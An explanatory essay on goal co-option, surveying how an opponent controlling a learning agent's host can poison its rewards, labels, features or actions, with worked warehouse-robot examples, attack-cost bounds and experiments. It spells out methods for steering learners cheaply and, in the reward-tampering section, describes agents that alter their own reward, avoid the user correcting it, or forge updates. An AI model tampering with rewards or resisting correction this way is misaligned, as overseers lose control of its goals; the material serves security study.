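# Goal co-option: when an opponent controls the system a learning agent runs on

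## What goal co-option is and where an opponent can intervene

In goal co-option, an attacker controls the system a learning machine runs on, or another system it relies on, and uses that control to change what the machine does. The attacker does not need to deceive the machine. For example, a stranger who edits the score a warehouse robot learns from can make the robot serve the stranger's purpose, even if its learning algorithm works correctly.

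The term comes from a 2019 paper by David Manheim on how agents that each pursue a measurable target can spoil one another's results. An agent here is any system that picks actions in pursuit of a goal. Goal co-option is the last of the five failures he lists. The others are accidental steering (agents together push a system somewhere that at least one of them did not foresee), coordination failure (agents with compatible goals clash), adversarial misalignment (one agent exploits the gaps in another's picture of the world) and input spoofing (one agent feeds another false or selected evidence). Manheim calls the learning agent the victim and the other party the opponent. The victim's host is the machines, software and stored files on which it trains or runs. The opponent uses its control of the host against the victim's owner.

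He gives three models of goal co-option. In external reward function modification, the opponent rewrites the rule that scores the victim, so that the victim pursues a different objective from the one its owner specified. In output interception, the opponent intercepts and alters the victim's output. In data or label interception, the opponent changes scoring rules or labels stored outside the victim, or the data that reaches the victim. He describes each model in one sentence without equations, so the details have to be inferred from how learning agents work.

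### The learning loop

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by acting and receiving numerical scores called rewards. At each step it observes the state of its environment (for the robot, its position and the parcel it carries), takes an action (turn, lift, drive on), and receives a reward along with the next state. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, describes the reward signal as defining the agent's goal. This is meant literally, because the robot has no separate knowledge of what its owner wants and so can't check the reward against it.

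The policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return, which Behzadan and Munir (2018), in *The Faults in Our Pi Stars*, an early survey of security in this field, define as

R_t = r_t + γ·r_{t+1} + γ²·r_{t+2} + …

Here r_t is the reward at step t, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Many learners also keep an experience memory, a store of past steps from which they draw random batches to train on. In the simplest arrangement, the owner freezes the policy after training and before use, so rewards no longer change it.

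Suppose the robot can reach a shelf by two routes. The short one takes 5 steps and crosses a walkway that people use, and the long one takes 9 steps and avoids it. The owner's reward function gives 20 for a delivery, subtracts 1 for each step and subtracts 5 for crossing the walkway. With γ = 1, the short route returns 20 − 5 − 5 = 10 and the long route returns 20 − 9 = 11, so the robot learns to take the long route. If an opponent lowers the walkway penalty from 5 to 3, the short route returns 12 and the robot learns to take that one instead.

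These figures are invented, but the mechanism is general. The agent learns whichever option has the larger return, so when two options score nearly the same, a small edit can change which one it learns. Manheim remarks that slight changes to a reward function may have effects that nobody notices until the system is deployed, and the robot shows one way this can happen. If the owner tests it on a floor without a walkway, a tampered robot and an untampered one both take the short route and earn the same score, so the difference doesn't appear until the robot works in a building with people in it.

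### Where the opponent can read and write

Textbook accounts, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) among them, describe an agent that interacts with an external environment. A diagram drawn that way has no place for goal co-option, because the two sides meet only through observations and actions. A working agent, though, is a program on a computer, and the computer is part of the world. Manheim takes this up in a forum post, *multi agent overoptimization and embedded agent world models*, where he says that one agent cannot easily hack the software another runs on if the two meet only through a defined channel. (He adds that it happens anyway, because designers keep building full programming languages into their interfaces.)

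In each step, a camera image arrives on the robot's host computer. The policy, a file of numbers, turns the image into a command, and other software sends the command to the motors. The robot's action changes the world, and the reward function scores the result. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) note in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that an implemented reward function is typically a program running on a nearby computer. The learner then stores the step in its experience memory and later updates the policy. A person or program with the right permissions can open any of this data and software.

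| Point on the loop | What reading it reveals | What writing to it allows | Manheim's model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Camera image on its way to the policy | What the robot sees | Altered or missing images | Data interception |
| Policy file | What the robot will do in any state | A different policy | None of the three |
| Command on its way to the motors | The action the robot chose | A different action | Output interception |
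| Reward function | What the owner values, and how much | A different objective | Reward function modification |
| Stored list of which parcel belongs on which shelf | The answers behind the score | Wrong deliveries that score as right | Label interception |
| Experience memory | Past states, actions and rewards | False or altered steps | Data interception |

The three models oddly leave out the policy file. Someone who replaces it clearly fits Manheim's general definition, since they control the host and change the victim's actions, but he does not list the case. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a more recent survey, gives attacks on the model itself their own category, alongside attacks on the state, the reward and the action. It also finds that most attacks in the literature disturb the state and relatively few touch the reward or the actions, so there is less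 research on two of the points where control of the host matters most.

The line between changing the reward function and changing labels is blurry too. A reward function that gives a reward of 20 for the right shelf has to look up the right shelf, for example in a list. An opponent can produce exactly the same rewards by editing either the formula or the list. Manheim's example of label interception is a "label flipping" attack on support vector machines, a kind of classifier. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert made the classifier worse by changing a limited number of training labels, while leaving the formula intact.

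How long the damage lasts depends on when the opponent intervenes. Editing the reward function during training changes the policy, and the change remains after the opponent has gone. The same edit has no effect once the owner has frozen the policy. Intercepting outputs during use leaves the policy intact, so the robot behaves properly again as soon as the interference stops. Interception during training is worse because, as Behzadan and Munir point out, manipulating the actuators (the parts that carry out an agent's actions) also corrupts the recorded experience. If the robot chooses left and the opponent turns it right, the learner records the consequences of going right as though they followed from going left.

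### What control of the host is worth

Manheim calls an insecure host a very tempting weak point because attacking it may take much less effort than fooling the victim. He does not measure the effort, but an experiment by Tretschk and colleagues, which Behzadan and Munir describe, makes his claim plausible. Tretschk and colleagues wanted a trained agent that played the video game Pong to pursue a reward of their choosing. Without changing the agent, they trained a second neural network to add disturbances to what the agent saw. This worked if the disturbances could be large enough, but it required complete knowledge of the agent, access to the game for training the second network, and a position between the game and the agent from which to alter the images. Someone who could edit the reward function before training would get a comparable result by changing a few lines of code.

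The comparison is a little unfair, because Tretschk and colleagues redirected an agent that was already trained, while the reward has to be edited before training ends. Holding a printed sign up to a camera is also easier than breaking into some hosts. Manheim's remark is limited to insecure hosts, and it holds for them.

An opponent can also use access only to observe the agent. Manheim does not count this as an attack in itself, but it can prepare for other attacks, and there is some evidence that it makes them more effective. In their survey, Behzadan and Munir report that when Huang and colleagues disturbed the inputs of agents playing Atari games, attackers who knew the training algorithm and its settings did more damage than attackers who did not. The survey also describes how Lin and colleagues used knowledge of the policy to interfere only when the agent strongly preferred its best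 action to its worst. Disturbing a quarter of the observations in this way did as much harm as disturbing all of them.

*Reward Delay Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes an opponent that can infer the contents of the learner's memory but cannot change them. The inference relies on side channels, which are indirect traces that a computation leaves behind. The opponent does harm by delaying rewards, because learning algorithms commonly assume that each reward arrives in step with the action that earned it.

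### False evidence from outside

Goal co-option is most easily confused with input spoofing. Manheim's examples of spoofing include fake reviews fed into a rating system and market orders that a trader places only to cancel. In the warehouse, an opponent might stick the wrong barcode on a shelf. The camera reads the barcode correctly and every program on the host works as it should, but the evidence is false. In the corresponding case of co-option, the barcode is right, but the opponent changes the reading after it reaches the host.

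The policy may receive exactly the same data in both cases, but the cases differ in where the opponent intervenes, which affects what defences work. A second camera or a comparison with the neighbouring shelves may catch a false barcode, but an opponent with wide access to the host can alter the second reading as well. Manheim adds that an opponent might also prefer to work inside the system because in some systems false data is impossible to produce or easy to detect, and modifying the inputs during training may leave less obvious traces.

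A corrupted reward does not prove that an opponent has gained access to the host. Behzadan and Munir describe a self-driving car whose reward depends on its distance from a destination, measured by GPS. An opponent who broadcasts false GPS signals gives the car wrong rewards, and so can teach it a wrong policy, without changing its software.

Manheim's forum draft, *(Some?) Possible Multi-Agent Goodhart Interactions*, defined goal co-option more broadly, including cases where an attacker finds exploitable quirks in the victim's goal function without changing it. The published paper classifies those cases as adversarial misalignment and limits goal co-option to opponents who control the system.

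There seems to be a good reason to treat goal co-option separately from adversarial misalignment. A more accurate model of its opponent would help a victim of adversarial misalignment, but it would not help a robot if an opponent has edited the walkway penalty in its reward function. Even if the robot predicted the opponent perfectly, it would still take the short route, because that route now scores higher. However, one commenter on *multi agent overoptimization and embedded agent world models* wrote that input spoofing and goal co-option seem like special cases of adversarial misalignment. Manheim's paper lends this some support, since it traces all five failures to models that do not fully account for what other agents do.

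### An agent that tampers with its own reward

In the AI safety literature, reward tampering often means that the agent itself interferes with its reward, with no outside opponent involved. Everitt and colleagues study this case and distinguish it from gaming, where an agent finds an unintended way to score highly without altering the scoring process.

Their running example is a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its reward at each step is

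R = θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area)

The user wants only diamonds, so θ_diamond should be 1 and θ_rock should be −1. But each parameter has a tile in the grid, and its value flips between −1 and +1 when the agent stands on that tile. An agent that maximises the reward it receives will set both parameters to +1 and then collect both diamonds and rocks. In goal co-option, the equation and the parameter changes can be the same, but somebody other than the agent makes the changes. The victim need not have an incentive to tamper or know that tampering is possible.

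Remedies for one problem therefore do not work for the other. Everitt and colleagues analyse agents that judge every future plan by their current reward function, so they have no motive to obtain an easier one later. Some of these agents try to preserve their current reward function. In the grid, where the initial parameters wrongly favour rocks, such an agent avoids the user who would correct them. Others are indifferent to changes and accept the correction. An indifferent agent would presumably accept an opponent's edit just as readily, since its design does not distinguish that edit from the user's correction.

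Another of their designs comes closer. The agent treats each correction as evidence of what the user wants, and it can disregard a source it knows to be untrustworthy. But the designer has to specify in advance how the evidence relates to the user's wishes, and that specification is also stored on the host.

### Who can hold the access

Manheim's definition requires the opponent to have control but doesn't specify how it got it. The opponent could be an intruder or someone who already has access. The operator of a computing platform may be able to read and change everything that its customers train there. An insider may have access to only one database, which is enough if it holds the labels. A software supplier can change the reward code before the owner installs it, without touching the running system. Everitt and colleagues imagine an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer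 and learns to forge one. The manufacturer, or anyone who has taken over its update server, could send a harmful update without forging it. When an application reaches a language model through a routing service, that service can read and rewrite the traffic in both directions.

The opponent may also be another AI agent. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes agents taking on more tasks in shared codebases and predicts that they will interact more as a result. If one agent's reward function is in a repository that another agent has permission to edit, the second agent can change the first one's goal without breaking into anything.

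## Changing the reward function

An agent that learns from rewards uses them to estimate how good each action is, and then prefers the actions with the highest estimates. An opponent who changes the rewards changes the estimates first and the behaviour afterwards. Many agents store the estimates as a Q-function, in which Q(s, a) is the return the agent expects if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. The Bellman equation, which *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* sets out, ties each estimate to the one after it:

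Q(s, a) = average of [R(s, a) + γ·Q(s′, a′)]

Here R is the reward function, γ is the discount factor, s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the policy takes there. Each estimate includes the next one, so a false reward also affects earlier decisions. The warehouse robot chooses its route at a fork several steps before the walkway. When the opponent cuts the walkway penalty from 5 to 3, the estimate for the crossing rises by 2. The estimate for the step before it then rises, and so on back to the fork, where the short route now scores higher.

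Q-learning, a widely used algorithm, moves its estimate a fraction α of the way towards each new piece of evidence. Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, write the update under attack as

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α)·Q(s, a) + α·[r + δ + γ·max Q(s′, ·)]

where δ is the opponent's change to the true reward r. If no single change is larger than Δ, the estimates eventually stay within Δ/(1 − γ) of their honest values. That is a loose limit. With γ = 0.9, changes of only 0.1 can move an estimate by as much as 1.

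### One rewrite or many small changes

The opponent can rewrite the reward function once, or leave it alone and alter individual rewards on their way to the learner. *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics* (Sun, Huo and Huang, 2020) describes the second method. The attacker intercepts the latest batch of states, actions and rewards and alters it before the learner uses it to update its policy. In a recommender system, for example, the attacker might hide a user's click or invent one.

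If the opponent makes the same change every time, the two methods give the learner the same numbers, but they differ in how long a single intervention lasts. Suppose the learning rate α is 0.1 and the opponent reports one reward 0.5 too low. The estimate for that action ends up 0.05 too low, and after twenty more trials of the action with honest rewards, the error shrinks to about 0.006. The effect of rewriting the function doesn't fade this way, because the rewritten function also scores those twenty trials. But a single false reward can do lasting damage if it makes the agent stop trying the action, because the agent then never receives the honest rewards that would correct its estimate.

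Altering rewards in transit also requires more planning. The learner generates its training data as it goes, so the attacker has to act before seeing what comes next. Sun and colleagues give an example in which an attacker trying to lower an agent's total reward steers it towards an action with a lower immediate reward. The action leads to a state with a much higher reward, so the attack helps the agent. They also argue that it is usually harder to make an agent do as badly as possible than to teach it a chosen policy, because the attacker must first find out what the worst behaviour is.

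They regard attacks that alter the environment itself as often unrealistic or difficult. That seems reasonable for an attacker on the network, but less so for goal co-option, where the environment may be a simulator on a machine the opponent controls. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues give training on an untrusted simulator as a practical case of their attack.

### Why it is cheaper to lower the alternatives

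Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues define the attack cost as the sum, over every step of training, of the absolute difference between the true reward and the reported one. The walkway edit has a high attack cost because it raises the score of the route the opponent wants, so the robot collects 2 false points on every short-route delivery, or about 20,000 over 10,000 deliveries. The opponent could instead leave the short route at its true 10 points and lower the long route's score by 3 points, to 8. The robot would still learn to take the short route, but it would receive false rewards only when it tried the long one.

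How often that happens depends on the learner. A learner's regret is the total reward it misses by not choosing the best action from the start. In a no-regret learner, regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. This is normally desirable.

Suppose such a learner chooses between two actions in each of 10,000 rounds. Action A gives an average reward of 0.8 and action B gives 0.5, but the opponent wants the learner to choose B. The opponent leaves the reward for B unchanged and subtracts 0.5 whenever the learner tries A, so A appears to give 0.3 on average. Measured by these altered rewards, each try of A adds 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 to the learner's regret. If the learner's algorithm keeps total regret to about 100, it can try A at most about 100 / 0.2 = 500 times. The opponent therefore subtracts at most about 500 × 0.5 = 250 in total.

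The owner loses far more than that. The learner chooses B in at least 9,500 rounds and gives up 0.3 of true reward each time, which comes to at least 2,850.

The opponent could create the same gap of 0.2 by leaving A's reward unchanged and reporting 1.0 for B, but then it would have to alter the reward in almost every round. The next table compares the two methods, assuming regret equals the square root of the number of rounds.

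| Rounds | Most trials of A | Cost of reporting 0.3 for A | Cost of reporting 1.0 for B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 500 | at most 250 | at least 4,750 |
| 1,000,000 | 5,000 | at most 2,500 | at least 497,500 |
| 100,000,000 | 50,000 | at most 25,000 | at least 49,975,000 |

Lowering A takes ten times as much total change when training lasts a hundred times as long. The total grows sublinearly, or more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average change per round falls towards zero.

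Attacking a better learner has a lower cost, because the learner gives up on A sooner. If regret were 50 instead of 100, the limit on the cost would fall to 125. A subtle change to the reward can also have a higher cost than a large one. If the opponent reports 0.45 for A, just below B, the learner may try A 2,000 times and the cost may reach 700. If the opponent reports 0, the limits are 200 trials and a cost of 160.

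An opponent who can edit the reward function can do all of this with one edit. The attack cost measures how much false reward reaches the learner, not the opponent's effort. It matters most to an opponent who must alter rewards one at a time or who wants to leave few false entries in the training records.

### Earlier attacks

Sun and colleagues trace targeted attacks, also called policy teaching, to Zhang and Parkes in 2008. Most of the later attacks they describe assume that the attacker knows the environment completely. In 2019, Ma and colleagues attacked agents that learn from a fixed batch of data, and Huang and Zhu attacked Q-learning. Sun and colleagues dropped the assumption of complete knowledge. Their attacker learns about the environment only by watching the victim, and it uses its limited number of interventions when a given change would shift the policy most. They report that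 it could stop agents from learning a good policy or teach them one the attacker chose. In *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS* (2026), Tashman and Cherkaoui mention other recent attacks that alter only a small fraction of the rewards.

Working attacks like these don't show when an attack must fail. Zhang and colleagues (2020) partly addressed that question for tabular problems, in which each combination of state and action has a separate reward. They let the attacker change any one reward by at most Δ. As Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues restate the result, an attack is feasible once Δ exceeds (1 + γ)/2 times the largest advantage that another action truly has over the target action. With γ = 0.9 and an advantage of 0.4, that threshold is 0.38.

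Wang, Xu and Wang (2022) then found the exact condition for linear bandits. A bandit is a problem like the choice between A and B, with actions and rewards but no changing state. In a linear bandit, the actions share a formula for their rewards. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues extended the condition to problems with many steps, which include the linear bandit as a special case.

### An exact test for cheap attacks

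They study linear Markov decision processes. A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model of the learning loop, with states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. In a linear one, a list of d numbers called features, φ(s, a), describes each combination of state and action. The expected reward at step h is φ(s, a)·θ_h, a weighted sum of the features. The next-state probabilities and the Q-values are also linear in the features.

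Training lasts for T episodes of H steps each. The opponent has a target policy π†, which picks the action π†(s) in state s. The process is attackable if, for any no-regret learner, some attack can make the learner follow π† in all but a vanishing share of episodes, at a total cost that grows more slowly than T.

To test this, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues solve a convex quadratic program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software handles efficiently. It looks for false reward weights θ†_h that make the gap ε as large as possible, subject to three constraints:

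1. Q†(s, π†(s)) ≥ Q†(s, a) + ε for every other action a
2. φ(s, π†(s))·θ†_h = φ(s, π†(s))·θ_h
3. ‖θ†_h‖ ≤ √d

The first two constraints apply in every state that the target policy visits. The first makes the target action's value at least ε higher than that of every alternative under Q†, the Q-function for the false rewards. The second keeps the target action's reward at its true value, so the opponent changes no reward when the learner takes that action. The third limits the size of the weights, and so the size of any single change.

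The theorem says that the process is attackable if and only if the largest possible ε is greater than zero.

A positive gap is enough, by the same argument as in the two-action example but with more steps. The opponent uses the false weights to compute a reward whenever the learner departs from the target policy, and otherwise does nothing. To the learner, this looks like an ordinary problem in which the target policy is best by at least ε. It can therefore depart from that policy at most regret/ε times, and each departure requires a limited amount of intervention by the opponent.

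The converse is harder to prove. Suppose the gap is negative but an attack still succeeds with a total change that grows more slowly than T. The learner then takes the target actions in nearly every episode, so the average change per visit shrinks toward zero and the learner's estimates for the target actions become accurate. Because the actions share weights, those estimates also partly determine its predictions for the other actions. If the learner still chooses the target actions, its estimates supply a solution to the program with a gap of at least zero, which contradicts the assumption. A gap of exactly zero doesn't help the opponent either, because success requires the target action to be strictly better.

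In the two-action example, A and B have separate weights. The second constraint fixes B at 0.5 and leaves A free, so the opponent can report 0.3 and create a positive gap.

Now suppose the two actions share one weight. A has the feature 1, B has the feature 0.5, and the true weight is 0.8, so A's reward is 0.8 and B's is 0.4. If the opponent keeps B's reward at 0.4, the weight has to be 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8, which puts A's reward back at 0.8. The gap is −0.4, so the opponent cannot succeed with only a little tampering. It can still report a low reward when the learner tries A, but the learner will infer from every honest reward for B that A is worth twice as much.

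Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues call such cases intrinsically robust, but their theorem doesn't show that every learner is safe. A process counts as attackable only if attacks that require little tampering work against every no-regret learner, so it counts as robust if even one such learner resists these attacks. The proof uses one algorithm, LSVI-UCB, which fits the weights to past data and adds a bonus for actions whose estimated value is uncertain. The researchers call it the standard version in the main text, but in the appendix proof they replace a setting that is normally fixed at 1 with one that grows during training.

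To solve the program, the opponent also needs to know the features and transition probabilities. Someone with full access to a simulator can probably read them. For opponents who can't, the paper gives a two-stage attack in which the opponent first steers the learner towards the target policy while collecting data, then penalises only actions that depart from that policy. Against one family of learners, and under many conditions, the cost grows no faster than about T^(3/4), which is sublinear but worse than the square root in the earlier table.

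### Experiments on simulated robots

Few realistic tasks are exactly linear, so Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues used CTRL, a method for learning features that make a task approximately linear. Because CTRL is partly random, repeated runs on the same task gave different features. The researchers labeled sets of features with a positive gap "vulnerable" and the others "robust", which let them compare the two groups without changing the task.

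For each of four tasks, they collected 100 sets of each kind and attacked a learner for up to 20,000 episodes. They trained an agent on a modified reward function to obtain a target policy. In Half-Cheetah, for instance, the task is to make a simulated two-legged robot run forwards, but the target policy makes it run backwards.

They tested each prediction by checking whether the total cost flattened out over time and whether the learner ended up behaving as the opponent wanted. The table gives the share of cases in which the result matched the prediction.

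| Task and target behaviour | Vulnerable: cost flattened | Vulnerable: target behaviour appeared | Robust: cost did not flatten | Robust: target behaviour did not appear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FrozenLake: miss the goal | 100% | 98% | 100% | 93% |
| Half-Cheetah: run backwards | 100% | 100% | 94% | 91% |
| MountainCar: climb the wrong hill | 100% | 98% | 92% | 88% |
| Pendulum: hold at 90 degrees | 100% | 97% | 95% | 93% |

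The program evidently gives some indication of how hard an attack will be, but the results for the robust cases are harder to interpret. In 12% of the robust MountainCar cases, the learner did adopt the target behaviour. This may not contradict the theorem, which allows an attack to succeed at a high cost. The cost check is also rough. It fits a straight line to the costs of the first 500 steps and tests whether later totals fall below it, so a cost that dropped slightly and then grew steadily forever would count as flattened. The table also covers only the attack built from the program. When the program finds no positive gap, that attack can be expected to fail, but the proof is still needed to rule out other low-cost attacks.

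It would also be a mistake to read the table as showing that some robots are safe. Half-Cheetah appears under both labels. The label belongs to the features that the learner happens to be using, and Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues themselves warn that the guarantee may not carry over to the original task. (Their conclusion is bolder, and says that the test accurately predicts attack success in the original environments.)

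In a separate test on artificial processes, noise was added to the program's inputs to see whether its verdict changed. Even a little noise in the features often changed the verdict, but noise in the transition probabilities never did. Noise in the true reward weights hardly affected the clear cases. At the highest noise level, the program still classified 98% of the clearly attackable and 100% of the clearly robust processes correctly. Near the boundary, accuracy fell from 98% without noise to 60%.

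### What robustness is worth on a captured host

In a robust process, cheap attacks fail. Whether this protects the owner depends on whether the opponent needs a cheap attack.

In the earlier example with one shared weight, the opponent can report −0.1 for B and −0.2 for A, which corresponds to a weight of −0.2 and makes B look better by 0.1. The opponent has to falsify every reward, by 0.5 for each trial of B and 1.0 for each trial of A. Over 10,000 rounds with a regret of 100, the changes add up to between 5,000 and 5,500, about twenty times the 250 in the two-action example. That might stop an opponent who has to intercept messages one by one, but it would hardly slow down one who can edit the reward function, because the edit is just as short.

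The learner's software could reject any reward outside the range from 0 to 1. The opponent then couldn't push the weight below zero, and no amount of tampering with rewards would make B look better than A. Rangi and colleagues (2022) constructed another target policy that an opponent cannot induce by poisoning rewards. But the check is itself a program on the host, so it has to run somewhere the opponent can't edit it.

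The theorem also treats the features as fixed, but on a real host they are stored data that the opponent can change. If the opponent swaps the two features, so that A has 0.5 and B has 1, the learner predicts that B's reward is twice A's. It will then prefer B even though every reward it receives is true. The attack cost is zero because the opponent hasn't changed any rewards. The theorem is explicitly about attacks on rewards alone, so a "robust" verdict doesn't imply protection against someone who controls the machine.

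Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues extend the program to a set of acceptable target policies, so that an opponent who cannot get the agent to adopt the exact target policy can settle for a similar one. The policies in the set must all visit the same states; otherwise the opponent has to test them one by one.

### Agents that learn after training has ended

Freezing the policy protects most agents from later changes to their rewards, but it doesn't protect agents that learn in context. Such an agent is a neural network whose weights stay fixed during use. Before each choice, it reads a record of its recent actions and rewards. Training on many practice tasks has taught it to work out a new task from such a record. An opponent who falsifies the rewards in the record can therefore mislead the agent without changing its weights.

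In *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2026) tested this on the Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT), a small network of the same type as GPT-2. In the main experiment, DPT chose among five actions in each of 500 rounds. Each action's average reward was a random number between 0 and 1, and individual rewards varied around that average.

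In each round, the attacker had a 40% chance of altering the reward. It added one of five fixed amounts, depending on the agent's action, and a penalty discouraged it from making these amounts too large overall. The researchers trained the attacker by trial and error to make the agent's true rewards as low as possible, without giving it a target policy.

They also trained a second version of DPT, AT-DPT, alongside a population of such attackers, so that it learned to find the best action from falsified records. For comparison, they used two classic bandit algorithms. Thompson sampling chooses each action in proportion to how likely it is to be the best, and UCB chooses the action with the highest plausible average reward. The table gives the regret after 500 rounds, measured in true rewards. Choosing at random would give a regret of about 167.

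| Learner | No attack | Random changes | Attacker trained against this learner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPT | 11.5 | 37.2 | 59.4 |
| Thompson sampling | 8.7 | 34.2 | 94.3 |
| UCB | 16.0 | 38.1 | 88.1 |
| AT-DPT | 13.0 | 38.7 | 24.2 |

The attack raised DPT's regret about fivefold, though DPT still did better than the classic algorithms. In a second experiment, where the ten actions shared a linear formula for their rewards, DPT did worse under attack than LinUCB, a classic algorithm for linear problems. The trained attackers raised DPT's regret from 3.35 to about 71 and LinUCB's from 3.51 to about 35. In a small grid world with two goals, one worth twice as much as the other, DPT's total reward fell from 307 to 144.

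The attacker alters about 40% of the rewards however long the agent runs, so the total change grows in proportion to the number of rounds, rather than more slowly as in the theorem. The limit on the combined size of the changes was 3, which would allow an attacker to subtract 3 from the best action's reward whenever it intervened. That would lower the action's apparent value by 1.2 on average, which is more than the whole range of true averages, so it's not surprising that ordinary algorithms fail. The size of the changes may also help explain why AT-DPT does so well, since Sasnauskas and colleagues suggest that it learns to discount rewards that would be implausible in the tasks it has practised on.

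AT-DPT's protection was also narrow. It did no better than the others under random changes, which it hadn't trained on. Its regret was about 88 against an attacker network that could adapt to its behaviour during the 500 rounds, compared with about 23 against the simpler attacker in the same set of runs. Training against adaptive attackers reduced the 88 to about 37, but raised regret without any attack from about 14 to 21. The adaptive result is probably more relevant to goal co-option, because someone who controls the host can watch the agent and adapt.

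Sasnauskas and colleagues call agents built on large language models a prime example of systems with this weakness, because outside tools and retrieved documents can easily contaminate what the agents read, but they didn't test such an agent. Their experiments do show that false rewards can still change what an agent does after its weights are frozen, if it keeps using those rewards to make decisions.

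## Intercepting actions while the agent is learning

An opponent can mislead a learning agent without changing any rewards. In action poisoning, the agent chooses an action, the opponent replaces it with a different one, and the agent attributes the result to the action it chose.

Suppose the warehouse robot reaches a fork with three ways out. The long route to the left returns 11, the short route over the walkway to the right returns 10, and the route straight ahead through a crowded loading bay returns 2. The opponent wants the robot to go right. Whenever the policy's command is "left", the opponent changes it to "straight ahead" before it reaches the motors, so the robot records that it chose left and earned 2. The robot soon learns to prefer right, and the opponent then rarely needs to change a command.

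### What changed actions can teach

Liu and Lai (2021), in *Provably Efficient Black-Box Action Poisoning Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the name "action poisoning" and proved how well such attacks can work. Their opponent sits between the agent and the environment. It sees every state, action and reward but can change only the actions, and each replacement must be an action available to the agent. Liu and Lai define the attack's "cost" as the number of steps at which the opponent changes the action, and its "loss" as the number of steps at which the agent does not choose the target policy's action.

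The loss is based on the actions the agent chooses, even when the opponent changes what actually happens. An opponent that overrode every command would get the behaviour it wanted from the first step, but it might have to keep overriding commands forever.

Liu and Lai start with an obvious method, the exchange attack, which swaps the best action with the target action. When the robot chooses right, it goes left and earns 11, and when it chooses left, it goes right and earns 10. The robot therefore learns to choose right, but the opponent has to intervene on nearly every delivery. The owner loses almost nothing because the robot still takes the long route.

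It is better to leave the target action alone and make the others look worse. For that, the opponent needs something worse to substitute. Liu and Lai's condition is that in every state and at every step,

V†(s) > min over a of Q†(s, a)

Here V†(s) is the return from following the target policy from state s, and Q†(s, a) is the return from taking action a once in state s and then following the target policy. At the fork, the worse action is "straight ahead". If the loading bay were closed, the opponent could replace "left" only with "right". Both commands would then return 10, and the robot would have no reason to prefer either.

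When the condition holds and the opponent knows the environment, it can replace every departure from the target policy with the worst available action. Liu and Lai prove that

expected cost ≤ expected loss ≤ R(T) / Δ_min

where T is the number of steps, R(T) is the limit on the learner's regret, and Δ_min is the smallest gap between the two sides of the condition. This is the same argument that made it cheap to lower the rewards of alternatives. At the fork, the gap is 8. If the robot's algorithm keeps its regret to 800 points, the robot can choose anything other than right at most 100 times, and the opponent never intervenes more often than that.

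An opponent who doesn't know the environment has to find out which action is worst. In LCB-H, Liu and Lai's attack for this case, the opponent learns this during the attack. When the agent departs from the target policy, the opponent usually substitutes the target action. With probability 1/H, where H is the number of steps in an episode, it instead substitutes the action whose value could plausibly be the lowest, given the data so far.

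Substituting the target action most of the time looks wasteful, since on its own it only produces a tie. But the opponent needs to know what each action leads to when the target policy takes over afterwards, and it gets reliable estimates only if enough episodes follow that policy. The price is a smaller gap. With ten steps per episode, a departure looks worse by only about a tenth of the true difference, so the agent takes longer to give up on it. The limit on the loss becomes roughly

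H·R(T) / Δ_min + 307·S·A·H⁴·log(2SAT/p) / Δ_min²

for S states and A actions, with probability at least 1 − 4p. R(T) now has to limit a stricter kind of regret, because the opponent's experiments make the environment appear to change from one episode to the next.

Liu and Lai tested the attack on three learning algorithms in a simulated loop of ten positions, with five possible moves and ten steps per episode. Across a billion episodes, the attack's cost and loss grew only logarithmically with the number of steps. The attack did nearly as well as a version that used the same 1/H mixture but knew the environment from the start.

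The simulation is more informative than the formula. Its average rewards ranged from 0.2 to 0.8, so Δ_min could not exceed 0.6 and the second term of the limit is more than 12 billion. The run had only 10 billion steps, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about it. The researchers deleted the worst action before choosing a target policy at random, so the test covers only target policies that meet their condition.

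*Provably Efficient Action-Manipulation Attack Against Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends the approach to actions that vary continuously, such as a steering angle. The amount of manipulation needed again grows more slowly than the length of training.

### Why one kind of change may not be enough

The closed loading bay suggests that an opponent who can change only actions cannot make the agent learn certain target policies. Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*. They also proved it for an opponent who can change only rewards, provided that every reported reward must stay between 0 and 1. In both cases, the attack can fail even if the opponent knows the environment completely.

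A two-step example shows why. An agent makes one choice, moves to a new state and collects a second reward there, with nothing further to choose. The target action pays 0.1. It then leads to a poor state, which pays 0.1, with probability 0.9, or to a rich state, which pays 0.9, with probability 0.1. Its expected total is

0.1 + (0.9 × 0.1) + (0.1 × 0.9) = 0.28

The other action pays 0.5 and always leads to the rich state, for a total of 1.4.

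If the opponent can change only rewards, it can report the 0.5 as 0, but the agent still collects 0.9 in the rich state. If the opponent can change only actions, it can replace the other action with the target action, but the agent then expects 0.28 from both. If the opponent can change both, it replaces the other action and reports the immediate reward as 0. The agent then expects 0 + 0.18 from the other action, which is less than the 0.28 it expects from the target action, so it learns the target action.

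| Opponent's change when the agent picks the other action | Apparent total, target action | Apparent total, other action | Does the agent learn the target action? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.28 | 1.40 | No |
| Report the immediate reward as 0 | 0.28 | 0.90 | No |
| Carry out the target action instead | 0.28 | 0.28 | Not reliably |
| Do both | 0.28 | 0.18 | Yes |
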